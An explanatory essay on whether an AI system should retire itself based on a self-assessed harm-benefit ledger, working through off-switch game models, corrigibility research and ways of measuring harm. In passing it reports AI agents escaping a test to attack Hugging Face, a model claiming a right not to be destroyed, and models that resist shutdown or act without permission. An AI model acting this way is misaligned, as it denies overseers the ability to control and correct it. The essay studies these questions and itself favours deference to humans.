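# Should an AI System Decide Its Own Decommissioning from a Self-Assessed Impact Ledger?

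## What would it mean for an AI system to retire itself on its own accounts?

People at companies and public agencies regularly decide to take AI systems out of service, usually because a newer system is better or the old one costs too much to run. Under a different arrangement, the system would make that decision itself. It would keep a running account of the good and harm it does to society, and shut itself down if the harm outweighed the good.

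An *impact ledger* is a running record of the benefits and harms attributed to an AI system, with a rule for combining them into a balance. *Decommissioning* means permanently ending a system's service, rather than pausing it or restricting what it may do. In *self-triggered withdrawal*, the system assesses its own ledger and ends its own service. The usual alternative is *deference*, in which a human who can switch the system off decides whether it continues. That human normally works for the *operator*, the company or agency that runs the system and is answerable for it.

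Nobody has published a standard, detailed proposal for self-triggered withdrawal under that name, but parts of one appear in AI ethics, law and AI companies' procedures for retiring their systems.

### The ledger and its balance

Each entry in a ledger gives one kind of effect and its size, such as the number of deaths averted or the number of people whose data leaked. The size only makes sense against a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the system. If someone consults a medical chatbot and reaches hospital in time, but would have done so anyway, the chatbot did not avert a death.

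Deaths, hours and leaked records do not add up until something puts them in a common unit. The ledger's weights do this, by stating what one unit of each effect is worth, most simply in dollars. If bᵢ is the amount of benefit i, hⱼ the amount of harm j, and wᵢ and vⱼ their weights, then the balance is

B = Σ wᵢbᵢ − Σ vⱼhⱼ

The remaining part is a threshold, T. The system withdraws when B falls below T. This condition is the *trigger*, and meeting it starts a pause, a review or a shutdown. Zero is the obvious threshold, but a cautious designer might set T higher to require a clear surplus, or somewhat lower so that one bad month does not end a useful service.

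Take an invented health-advice assistant and its first year of service, with a life valued at $10 million.

| Entry | Amount | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 40 | $10 million each | +$400 million |
| Users' time saved | 2 million hours | $20 an hour | +$40 million |
| Deaths from false reassurance | 25 | $10 million each | −$250 million |
| Private data exposed | 50,000 people | $500 each | −$25 million |
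| Running cost | one year | n/a | −$5 million |
| Balance | | | +$160 million |

With a threshold of zero, the assistant stays in service, although counting sixteen more deaths that nobody had traced to it would reduce the balance to zero.

The figures are made up, but AI systems do give false reassurance. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health guidance, including advice on how urgently to see a doctor. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of the tool, published in *Nature Medicine* that February. NDTV reported that the tool rated 52% of the clear emergencies in the test as less urgent than they were. Because the cases were simulated, they show how often the advice goes wrong but not how many people follow it and come to harm, which is the number a ledger-keeper needs.

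### Recording, judging and acting

An AI system that retires itself does three jobs that different parties could do. It notices and records its effects, judges them by applying the weights and comparing the balance with the threshold, and acts by ending the service. Hospitals, for instance, could record the assistant's mistakes, while a regulator judged the balance and the operator switched the assistant off.

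One rival arrangement is a *sunset clause*, a rule that ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Another is an *independent impact audit*, an assessment of a system's effects by people who neither built it nor profit from its continued operation.

| Arrangement | Who records effects | Who judges the balance | Who ends the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-triggered withdrawal | The system | The system | The system |
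| System reports, people decide | The system | The operator or a regulator | The operator or a regulator |
| Sunset clause | Nobody has to | Whoever may renew the permission | Nobody has to: the permission lapses on the date |
| Independent impact audit | Outside auditors | Outside auditors | The operator or a regulator, on the auditors' findings |

The table doesn't show who chooses the weights. If people fix the weights and the threshold in advance, a self-judging system supplies only the facts and the arithmetic. Letting the system set the weights too gives it much more authority, because it then decides what a life is worth relative to an hour of somebody's time.

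*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) approaches the same problem through law, arguing that any regime for halting a machine has to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts. Under self-triggered withdrawal, the system is both the party that may order the stop and the one whose knowledge counts, and it also wrote the record used as evidence.

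The system depends most on others when it has to act on its verdict. A language model only produces text. As Perez points out, the program around the model holds the email account and sends the message. Similarly, the assistant can end its service only if the operator has connected its verdict to the off switch. If the operator also keeps its own switch, the system gains the power to stop itself without reducing people's power to stop it. If the operator promises to leave the decision to the ledger, the system decides whether to continue as well as whether to stop, and the assistant's +$160 million would settle the question for the year without anyone else examining it.

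### What there is to switch off

"Shutting down the AI" can refer to at least four things, and a verdict on one of them need not touch the others.

The smallest thing an AI system could retire is a single running copy. Perez describes an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. That copy ended itself for a bad reason, and ending one copy leaves the others running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that strong systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

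A service is the product that people use, such as the health assistant, including all of its running copies. A model version is the particular trained network that the service runs on. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released version, recommends a replacement, and lets requests to the old version fail after the retirement date. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way on November 30, 2026, and a service built on it could keep running by moving to Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models is to free capacity for new ones, not that their harms outweigh their benefits.

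The last item is the model's stored weights, the numbers that make up the trained network (not the weights in a ledger). Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired version can return. Retirement may not end access either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but all paying users of its chat site can still talk to it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Australian government's rules for its own agencies lean towards erasure. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* tells agencies to shut down and wipe the servers and storage dedicated to a retired system, but to preserve its compliance records for later audits and inquiries.

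The ledger must cover the same thing that a negative balance would retire. The deaths and saved hours in the health assistant's ledger are attributed to the service. If a negative balance retired only the model version, the operator could run the same service on a new version the next morning, and the advice might be no better.

A pause is different from all of these. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and returned Fable 5 to service worldwide on July 1, after training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order. Perez rightly treats the episode as a stop, but neither model was decommissioned. Fable 5 is also an example of a restriction, because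 from its first release its filters had passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

The ledger would also stay open after decommissioning, because some effects outlive the system. Frimpong (2026) collects these effects in *AI Debris*: skills that staff have lost, skewed labels left in databases, and harm that nobody has made good. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021, two years after the algorithm's last use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. A system that switched itself off on the day its balance turned negative would leave someone else to record effects like these and repair the harm.

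### The nearest relatives

The closest thing in print to a system proposing its own retirement on these grounds is an interview in *Giving AI a voice* (Fay and Flöther, 2025). On January 26, 2025, Fay and Flöther asked ChatGPT 4o mini, a small OpenAI model, about AI rights. They brought up *Mrs. Davis*, a television series in which a superintelligence shuts itself down, and then asked the model why it would want to retire. The model listed "Harm Outweighs Help" as its second reason, between a fulfilled purpose and a loss of autonomy. Under that heading, it cited over-reliance on AI and unintended harm, bias or inequality, and included the condition "If I had the awareness to evaluate my net impact".

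This is not evidence that the model would do any such thing. The question presupposed a wish to retire, and a language model asked for reasons will supply them. Earlier in the conversation, the model had said the most crucial right for an AI was the right not to be destroyed arbitrarily. Further down its list, it added that at present it would not "want" to retire. Fay and Flöther ran the conversation once, then edited it and merged some answers. The interview does show that the idea is easy to state, but it contains no entries or weights, and no way to find out whether the harm outweighs the help.

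The name "ledger" has a precedent in a record kept by people, the *Ledger of Harms*. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit organisation critical of social media, put this collection of research findings about damage from technology platforms online. The June 2021 version sorts the findings under eight headings, including children, attention, mental health and elections. A typical entry reports an experiment with more than 1,600 American adults, in which a month away from Facebook improved well-being. In *New CHT Project & Feedback Request*, a staff member, Lydia, announced the first version and hoped that it would inform the public and help designers, companies, politicians and journalists. People disagreed about who should keep this ledger too. A forum member replied that the community should keep it in the open, instead of sending suggestions into a "black box".

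It lists harms by category, with no benefits to set against them, no weights and no trigger for action, and it covers a whole industry, whereas an impact ledger would cover one system. Other documents supply some of what it lacks. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, publishes tables of both harms and benefits from AI and leaves the weighting to whoever uses them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil-rights group, offers 60 questions that can be scored. NFHA's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits* (2026) says that most assessments happen before a system goes into use and pay too little attention to benefits, so they cannot show whether the system improves on the status quo. In all of these documents, people make the judgments.

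*Shutdown-Seeking AI* and Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) also describe systems designed to switch themselves off, but the trigger is dangerous capability rather than a tally of benefits and harms.

### The case for letting the system do it

The argument begins with the information available to the system. An assistant that handles every conversation could search all of them for a pattern of bad advice, while each doctor sees only a few patients and the regulator waits for complaints. Operators can be slow to learn what their own systems have done. In July 2026, some 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents' messages had contained that information all along. But the agents were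 also the attackers, so the case is a poor argument for leaving the reporting to them.

If a user of the health assistant stays at home on its advice and dies, they cannot write back to report it. The *recording rate*, meaning the share of actual harms that reach the ledger, could therefore be lowest for deaths, the gravest entry. The system may well be the first to detect a leak of private data, but it probably won't be the first to learn of these deaths.

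Speed is a better argument for self-retirement. Perez finds that existing law copes with harm once it is visible but does badly at two extremes: small harms that need stopping before they add up, and catastrophes that unfold faster than a court or agency can assemble a record. Twenty-five deaths over a year, each looking like an ordinary illness, are an example of the first. A system could recompute its balance after every conversation and act within seconds.

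People often don't stop a harmful AI system even when they can. Perez had two language models from rival companies code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system while it was doing the harm. In 340 of those 972, a stop was available and nobody used it; in most of the others, someone would first have needed the legal authority. These numbers are rough, because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases and the catalogue contains only what became public. The 340 cases are still some evidence that giving a human the means to stop a system is not enough, though they do not show that the systems involved would have stopped themselves.

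The operator also earns money from every further month of service, while users and strangers bear most of the harm. The Center for Humane Technology describes its ledger as a list of costs missing from the platforms' balance sheets. One entry cites a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, according to which the company's own recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The *Wall Street Journal* investigation behind that entry reported that senior staff repeatedly ignored, weakened or shut down attempts to fix the problem. Operators do sometimes act against their own revenue. Companies themselves decided on 76 of the 241 stops that Perez counted, more than either courts or governments ordered. But an operator that profits from continuing is a poor judge of whether to continue. A system with no salary or shares might look like a better judge, though the same reasoning would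 favour a regulator or an outside auditor just as much.

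## When is it better for a system to switch itself off than to let people choose?

A judge with money at stake can still be worth asking if enough of their verdicts are right. We can calculate how many is enough using a model called the *off-switch game*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues devised it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to find out when a machine built to serve people has reason to leave its off switch working.

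### The game

The game has two players, a human and an AI system, and the system moves first. The system is considering an action whose value to the human is U. For a system deciding on its own retirement, that action is staying in service. Stopping has a value of zero, so U is positive if people are better off with the system running and negative if they are worse off. The system's only aim is to benefit the human, but it can only assign probabilities to the possible values of U. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the system in advance.

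The system has three options:

- It can continue without asking. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U, weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing to continue and accepting the answer. A human who chooses correctly lets it run when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

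With such a human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

Neth (2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

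Waiting for Alice's answer helps only because her answer is linked to what the booking is worth to her. If lightning decided whether the system stayed on, waiting would be worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

If a human always chooses correctly and consulting them has no downside, there is no advantage in the system switching itself off without asking. Even a system that expects to do harm should ask, because its estimate may be wrong and the human would know.

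A ledger of past impact is evidence about U and should shift the probabilities in this game, but U concerns the future. Suppose the invented health assistant ended the year with a negative balance because of a fault that the operator repaired in December. Another year of service could still be well worth having, and a system that retired on the balance alone might do so because of a problem that no longer exists.

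### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The toddler should not have an off switch. Adults make mistakes too, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the value of deferring to a human for any beliefs the system may hold and any pattern of human error.

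A simple version is enough here. Let p be the probability that continuing does good, G the size of the good, L the size of the harm if it does harm instead, and e the probability that the human chooses wrongly. The system delivers G only when the human rightly lets it run, and causes L only when the human wrongly does so:

value of deferring = (1 − e) × p × G − e × (1 − p) × L

In the first case, the system probably does good. U is +100 with probability 0.6 and −80 with probability 0.4. Continuing is worth 60 − 32 = 28, and deferring is worth 60 − 92e. Deferring is better when e is below about 0.35. Above that, the system would do better to continue without asking.

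If the outlook is reversed, so that U is +100 with probability 0.3 and −80 with probability 0.7, continuing is worth 30 − 56 = −26, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to the human is worth 30 − 86e. Deferring is again the best option while e is below about 0.35, but above that self-shutdown is better.

| Human error rate | Deferring, when continuing is worth +28 | Best option | Deferring, when continuing is worth −26 | Best option |
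|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Defer | 30 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 50.8 | Defer | 21.4 | Defer |
| 0.2 | 41.6 | Defer | 12.8 | Defer |
| 0.35 | 27.8 | Continue | −0.1 | Switch off |
| 0.5 | 14 | Continue | −13 | Switch off |

The two thresholds are close only because of the numbers chosen. If A is the expected gain, p × G, and B is the expected loss, (1 − p) × L, then asking helps only when e is less than the smaller of A and B, divided by A + B. This threshold is 32/92 for the first system and 30/86 for the second. It never exceeds one half, so asking a human who does no better than a coin toss never helps.

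The acceptable rate of human error also shrinks as the evidence becomes more one-sided. If the second system had only a 2% chance of doing good, A would be 2 and B would be 78.4, and a human would have to err less than 2.5% of the time to be worth consulting. Few reviewers are that reliable. Self-shutdown therefore makes the most sense when the evidence of harm is strong, provided it is as strong as the system estimates.

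### The price of waiting

The original game assumes that answering takes the human no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop that assumption in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a system learns what a person wants by watching and asking. Somebody has to read the system's proposal and think about it while the system waits. A household robot that asked permission before every small movement would be very safe but nearly useless.

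Waiting for a human decision causes a loss c, measured in the same units as U. For the system with the poor outlook and a human who errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 21.4 − c. Self-shutdown is better only if c exceeds 21.4, which is a large loss when a faultless answer with no loss from waiting would be worth only 30.

A long enough review would lead to a loss that large. Suppose the figures describe one year of service, with good and harm spread evenly over it, and the system keeps running during the review. Each month of review then adds about 4 to the loss, of which 2.2 is expected harm and 1.8 comes from the human's decision covering one month less. The total passes 21.4 after nearly five and a half months, and a slow regulator could well take that long.

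But the system could pause while it waits. A pause removes the expected harm and leaves only a loss of 1.8 a month from the delay, which would take the whole year to use up the 21.4. Apart from the reviewers' time, pausing and asking is therefore never worse than shutting down permanently, however long the review takes. Speed, which seemed the better argument for self-retirement, supports letting a system pause itself but not letting it shut itself down permanently.

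It can be better for a system to switch itself off when its service is hard to pause while people decide, or when the decision is too small to review. For example, deciding whether to stop a single running copy with ten minutes of work left does not justify an hour of someone's attention.

A system can also have more to lose by waiting for a human decision when it has rivals. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether systems still defer to people when several systems interact. If each of two competing systems expects the other to act without consulting anyone, the one that waits is at a disadvantage, so two systems that would defer on their own may both act without asking. This gives systems a reason to continue without permission, so it hardly supports letting them switch themselves off.

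### A system too sure of its estimate

The calculations so far take the system's probabilities at face value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer, Δ, as the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. For a system whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the system continue when its value is U, and E[π′(U)], the average slope of π, measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U. C is the event that the human overrules the system's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking, which grows with the system's uncertainty. The second is the expected loss if the human overruled the system at random.

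As σ shrinks towards zero, deferring no longer brings a benefit but still carries the loss. A system that is certain of U has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. With anyone else, it follows its own estimate, continuing if that is positive and switching itself off if it is negative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the system estimates human preferences from signals. If the human in that model is imperfectly rational, the system will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

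Even when Rob's confidence is justified, he has little reason to ask. In another of Neth's versions of the hotel example, the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she will like it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. By the formula above, booking without asking would be better if Rob misheard Alice's answer more than about 1.2% of the time.

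Unjustified confidence does more damage. In the earlier example, the system has a 30% chance of doing good and the human errs 10% of the time. If the system wrongly puts its chance at 2%, it calculates that deferring to the human is worth −6 and shuts itself down, although deferring was actually worth 21.4. If it wrongly puts its chance at 98%, it calculates that continuing is worth 96.4 and deferring 88, so it continues. Continuing is actually worth −26, so this mistake loses 47.4 compared with deferring, more than twice the loss from the mistaken shutdown. Self-triggered withdrawal doesn't prevent this mistake, because a system that sure of its own good effects never meets its trigger. Experiments are needed to measure how overconfident real systems are about themselves.

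### A wrong model of what people value

A system can also be wrong about what counts as good. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) begins with the case for disobedience. It considers a robot that infers what a human wants from the human's orders, which are sometimes wrong. If the robot's model of the human is right, the best such robot does at least as well as one that follows every order, and better if the human is not perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. When the human is more erratic, the robot can eventually gain more, but it learns more slowly because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

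Milli and colleagues then tested robots with incorrect models of what the human cared about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the human, they left some of those features out of the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still outperformed one that always obeyed.

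An impact ledger is a model of this kind, and its entries are the features. The health assistant's ledger has no entry for skills that doctors lose by relying on it. This omission makes the balance inexact and, if the simulations are any guide, also makes the system too ready to overrule a doctor who objects because of that loss of skill. Milli and colleagues tested a remedy in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can account for them, and keeps obeying if the model cannot. They recommend that, for now, designers "err on the side of obedience".

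*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a cruder fault, a flipped sign. In one system out of ten, a programming error makes the system count a large harm as a large benefit. Independently, the available action has a 50% chance of being the harmful kind. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the system takes an action worth -50 to people while calculating a gain of 54. These cases lower the average outcome by 2.5, and since no outcome in the game is worth more than 2, people lose on average whatever instructions they give.

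Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system calculates that continuing is worth more than obeying. Carey then hard-coded the system to stop when told to, whatever it calculates. With this change, people can expect to gain 0.9, but they lose this gain if the system can find a way to avoid the instruction. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes sound systems stop as well as faulty ones, which leaves people with no gain.

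Counting harm as benefit is about the worst error a self-assessed ledger could contain. Suppose the health assistant counts every hour of use as a benefit, but many of those hours come from anxious people who can no longer stop checking their symptoms. The more harm it does, the higher its balance rises and the further it gets from the point at which it would switch itself off. A person with a separate switch may make other mistakes, but wouldn't necessarily mistake this harm for a benefit.

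### When each side knows something the other does not

The argument for self-retirement depends on the assistant seeing every conversation while the regulator sees a few complaints. In the original off-switch game, however, the human knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes this by letting each player see only part of the situation.

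If either side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can provably make the decision alone with no loss. A system that met this condition would never need to ask the human. No other result in this literature supports self-triggered withdrawal as strongly, but the condition is hard to meet because the system would also have to know whatever people know about their own preferences.

More often, the human and the system each know something the other doesn't. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a human wants to delete some files, and only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI assistant has code for the job, and only it knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

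| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New version running | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on the new version and no on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since little can go wrong, and asks only about new-version code. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. In this example the assistant acts without asking, but the same arithmetic applies to stopping. If switching off had the payoffs in the table and continuing were worth 0, the best plan would be for the system to switch itself off on one kind of evidence and ask on the other.

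An obvious remedy is for the system to tell people what it knows. Garber and colleagues show that if it can report everything it has observed, the human can decide alone and the outcome is no worse. The assistant's access to every conversation is therefore a reason for it to report fully. It is a reason to let the assistant decide only if a full report is impossible.

Partly improving what the human knows or what the assistant can communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In some other games, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes the best plan from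 always deferring to almost never deferring. Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that such effects can occur, and leave open how often they would occur in practice.

### Building deference in

In all these models, a system defers because its own calculation favours deferring. Neth doubts that it reliably will. The argument for asking people resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Correct updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real systems could only approximate it. An agent that allows for any chance of updating wrongly should turn down free information in some situation, though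 such situations might be rare. Neth also grants that nothing in the design of today's models obviously corresponds to these decision rules.

Repeated decisions give a system more reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. In the first round, the system proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. A system that maximises value will stay on, do nothing that round and propose something else in the next, because 99 rounds remain. They fix this by letting the human also answer "wait", so that "shut down" means no better action is left to try.

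Designers could instead build deference in directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) presents a theoretical design for this. The design is meant to produce *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by those responsible for it, without resisting or provoking either. The system has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. Their weights are so far apart that no amount of usefulness can make up for a breach of any of the other four.

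The top goal gives the system +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for either acting without approval or switching itself off. Nayebi takes the penalty for switching off from a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, which requires that a system have no incentive to press its own off button. By that standard, switching itself off is as much a failure as ignoring the human.

Nayebi proves that a system with these goals waits for the human whenever it can, regardless of what each of them knows or how often the human errs. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth −4.4 to the system with the poor outlook and switching off is worth 0, but Nayebi's system would still defer. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible system can do more harm than good and a beneficial one can resist correction.

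Nayebi secures both by assuming that stopping is not itself harmful on average, and that the human is *vigilant*, meaning they switch the system off whenever the available evidence favors stopping. But stopping might be harmful on average in a hospital that can no longer work without the system, and an operator that earns money from every month of service could easily fail to be vigilant.

### Where self-shutdown comes out ahead

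That operator would seldom stop a good system but would often leave a bad one running. If the operator never wrongly stops the earlier system with the poor outlook, but leaves it running with probability m when it does harm, then deferring is worth 30 − 56m, and self-shutdown is better once m exceeds 0.54.

Perez's counts from the AI Incident Database give a very rough estimate of m. People failed to use 340 opportunities to stop a system and used 241, a failure rate of 59%. The true rate is probably lower, because the database leaves out systems that people stopped before any harm occurred. Even so, the figure is close enough to the threshold that self-shutdown could be better than deferring to a negligent operator. Deferring to a better judge would still be the better choice, since an outside reviewer who erred 20% of the time in either direction would raise the value of asking back to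 12.8.

Self-shutdown is therefore the best choice only if the system rightly expects to do harm and every possible reviewer would be too unreliable or too expensive, even with the full ledger to read and the service paused in the meantime. Shutting down a single faulty copy of the health assistant could meet these conditions many times a day, and the operator could start another copy if the shutdown was a mistake. Permanently retiring the whole service would seldom meet them, because so much is at stake that a competent review is almost always worth its cost.

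## Can an AI system's harms and benefits be added up?

A review of the health assistant, whether by people or by the assistant itself, would start from its balance of +$160 million. That figure depends on four assumptions, any of which reasonable people could reject: that the assistant caused 25 deaths and averted 40, that the right comparison is with no service at all, that one year is long enough to judge, and that a death caused counts as much as a death averted.

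### Causing harm

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is counterfactual: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into something a computer can calculate. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo. If U is how well off the person ended up, and D is how well off they would have been under the default, then

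harm = max(0, D − U)

benefit = max(0, U − D)

Nobody observes D, so Richens and colleagues average over its possible values, given everything that did happen.

Richens and colleagues open with the example of a disease that kills half of the people who have it. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A risky one cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the mild treatment rescues 30% of patients and harms nobody, while the risky one rescues 40% and kills 10% who would have recovered on their own. Benefit minus harm is 30% for both, yet doctors prefer the mild treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the treatment's average advantage over the default.

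The health assistant is like the risky treatment, so its ledger is harder to fill in than it looks. An ideal experiment that gave some people the assistant and others nothing would show only that 15 fewer people died. Forty deaths averted and 25 caused would fit that result, but so would 15 averted and none caused, or 100 averted and 85 caused. To tell these apart, someone has to investigate individual deaths. Even the difference of 15 would be hard to detect. If the assistant had a million users and 0.5% of them died in an ordinary year, chance alone would move the total of 5,000 deaths by about 70 in either direction.

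The counterfactual definition also gives strange results when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a man with chest pain asks two chatbots, both tell him to rest, and he stays at home and dies. If either answer alone would have kept him at home, he would still have died without the other, so by this definition neither chatbot harmed him and neither ledger records his death.

A backup cause creates the same problem. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a philosopher's example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died without it. They ask what would have happened without the heart attack, holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. In that case Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. This method cannot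 single out one chatbot's answer as the cause of death for the man with chest pain, because he lives only if both answers change. Each answer is therefore part of a joint cause.

Beckers and colleagues count causing a worse outcome as harm only if the person also ends up below a default level of well-being. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who depends on tips, but perhaps not a European one, who does not expect any. People can disagree about the default, and they regard this as a strength of the definition. They describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with the outcome under a human reader, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.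 The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default, which is useful in court even though it doesn't settle which default is right. But a ledger has to produce a number, so somebody must choose the default beforehand.

The choice of default action can also remove harms by definition. Beckers and colleagues object that if Richens and colleagues take following clinical guidelines as the default, a doctor who follows them can't harm anyone, even a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction to the prescribed drug. An operator could exclude the assistant's harms in the same way by making the operator's own approved policy the default.

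Both papers are about when an action harmed someone. Whether to withdraw a service depends instead on what would happen without it, so here the cannonball does count. If the assistant's users would move to another chatbot that gives the same bad advice, retiring the assistant saves nobody, though the dead man's family may still deserve compensation from its operator. A ledger used to decide compensation should therefore record what actually caused each harm, and one used to decide withdrawal should record what difference withdrawal would make.

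This second kind of ledger can keep two bad systems running. Each of the two chatbots could correctly calculate that its own withdrawal would change nothing, because the other would remain, even though withdrawing both would save lives. A regulator with power over both could order them withdrawn, but a ledger that covers only one system's withdrawal does not include the effect of withdrawing both.

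### Compared with what?

So far the assistant's rival has been nothing. Suppose a health service could instead run a phone line staffed by nurses.

| Entry | Health assistant | Nurse phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 40 (+$400 million) | 30 (+$300 million) |
| Users' time saved | 2 million hours (+$40 million) | 1 million hours (+$20 million) |
| Deaths from false reassurance | 25 (−$250 million) | 5 (−$50 million) |
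| Private data exposed | 50,000 people (−$25 million) | None |
| Running cost | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Balance against no service | +$160 million | +$265 million |

The assistant is $105 million worse than the nurses' phone line, so a system with a threshold of zero would shut itself down if compared with the nurses but keep running if compared with no service. Assuming that both services cost the same to run favors the nurses, but their phone line would still come out better as long as it cost less than $110 million a year.

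The right baseline depends on what people would do after the shutdown. If nobody opens the phone line, retiring the assistant loses $160 million worth of good. The assistant can't open the phone line itself and may not have information about whether anybody else will, but the health service knows or can decide.

Baselines also change. Suppose the phone line already exists and closes because everyone has switched to the assistant. The only alternative left is no service, so driving out a better competitor has raised the assistant's balance from −$105 million to +$160 million, although its advice is no better than before.

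### Sharing credit and blame

When the assistant prevents a death, it does so because a developer trained the model, an operator offered it to the public, and a user took its advice. If any one of them had been missing, the person would have died. Each can therefore claim full credit, and three separate ledgers would record three lives saved instead of one. The case of the two chatbots produced the opposite error, because one person died and no ledger recorded the death.

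The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids both errors. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The developer, operator and user then get a third of a life each, and the two chatbots get half a death each. The shares always add up to the total, but calculating them requires estimating what every possible combination of parties would have achieved.

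Dividing credit and blame less carefully can produce almost any result. The operator could argue that the 25 people who died had also ignored their symptoms, and accept only half the blame, which raises the balance to +$285 million. A critic could reply that ambulance crews and surgeons earned half the credit for the 40 deaths averted, and that the operator should take all the blame for the 25, which lowers the balance to −$40 million. Neither argument is unreasonable, but each applies one rule to benefits and another to harms.

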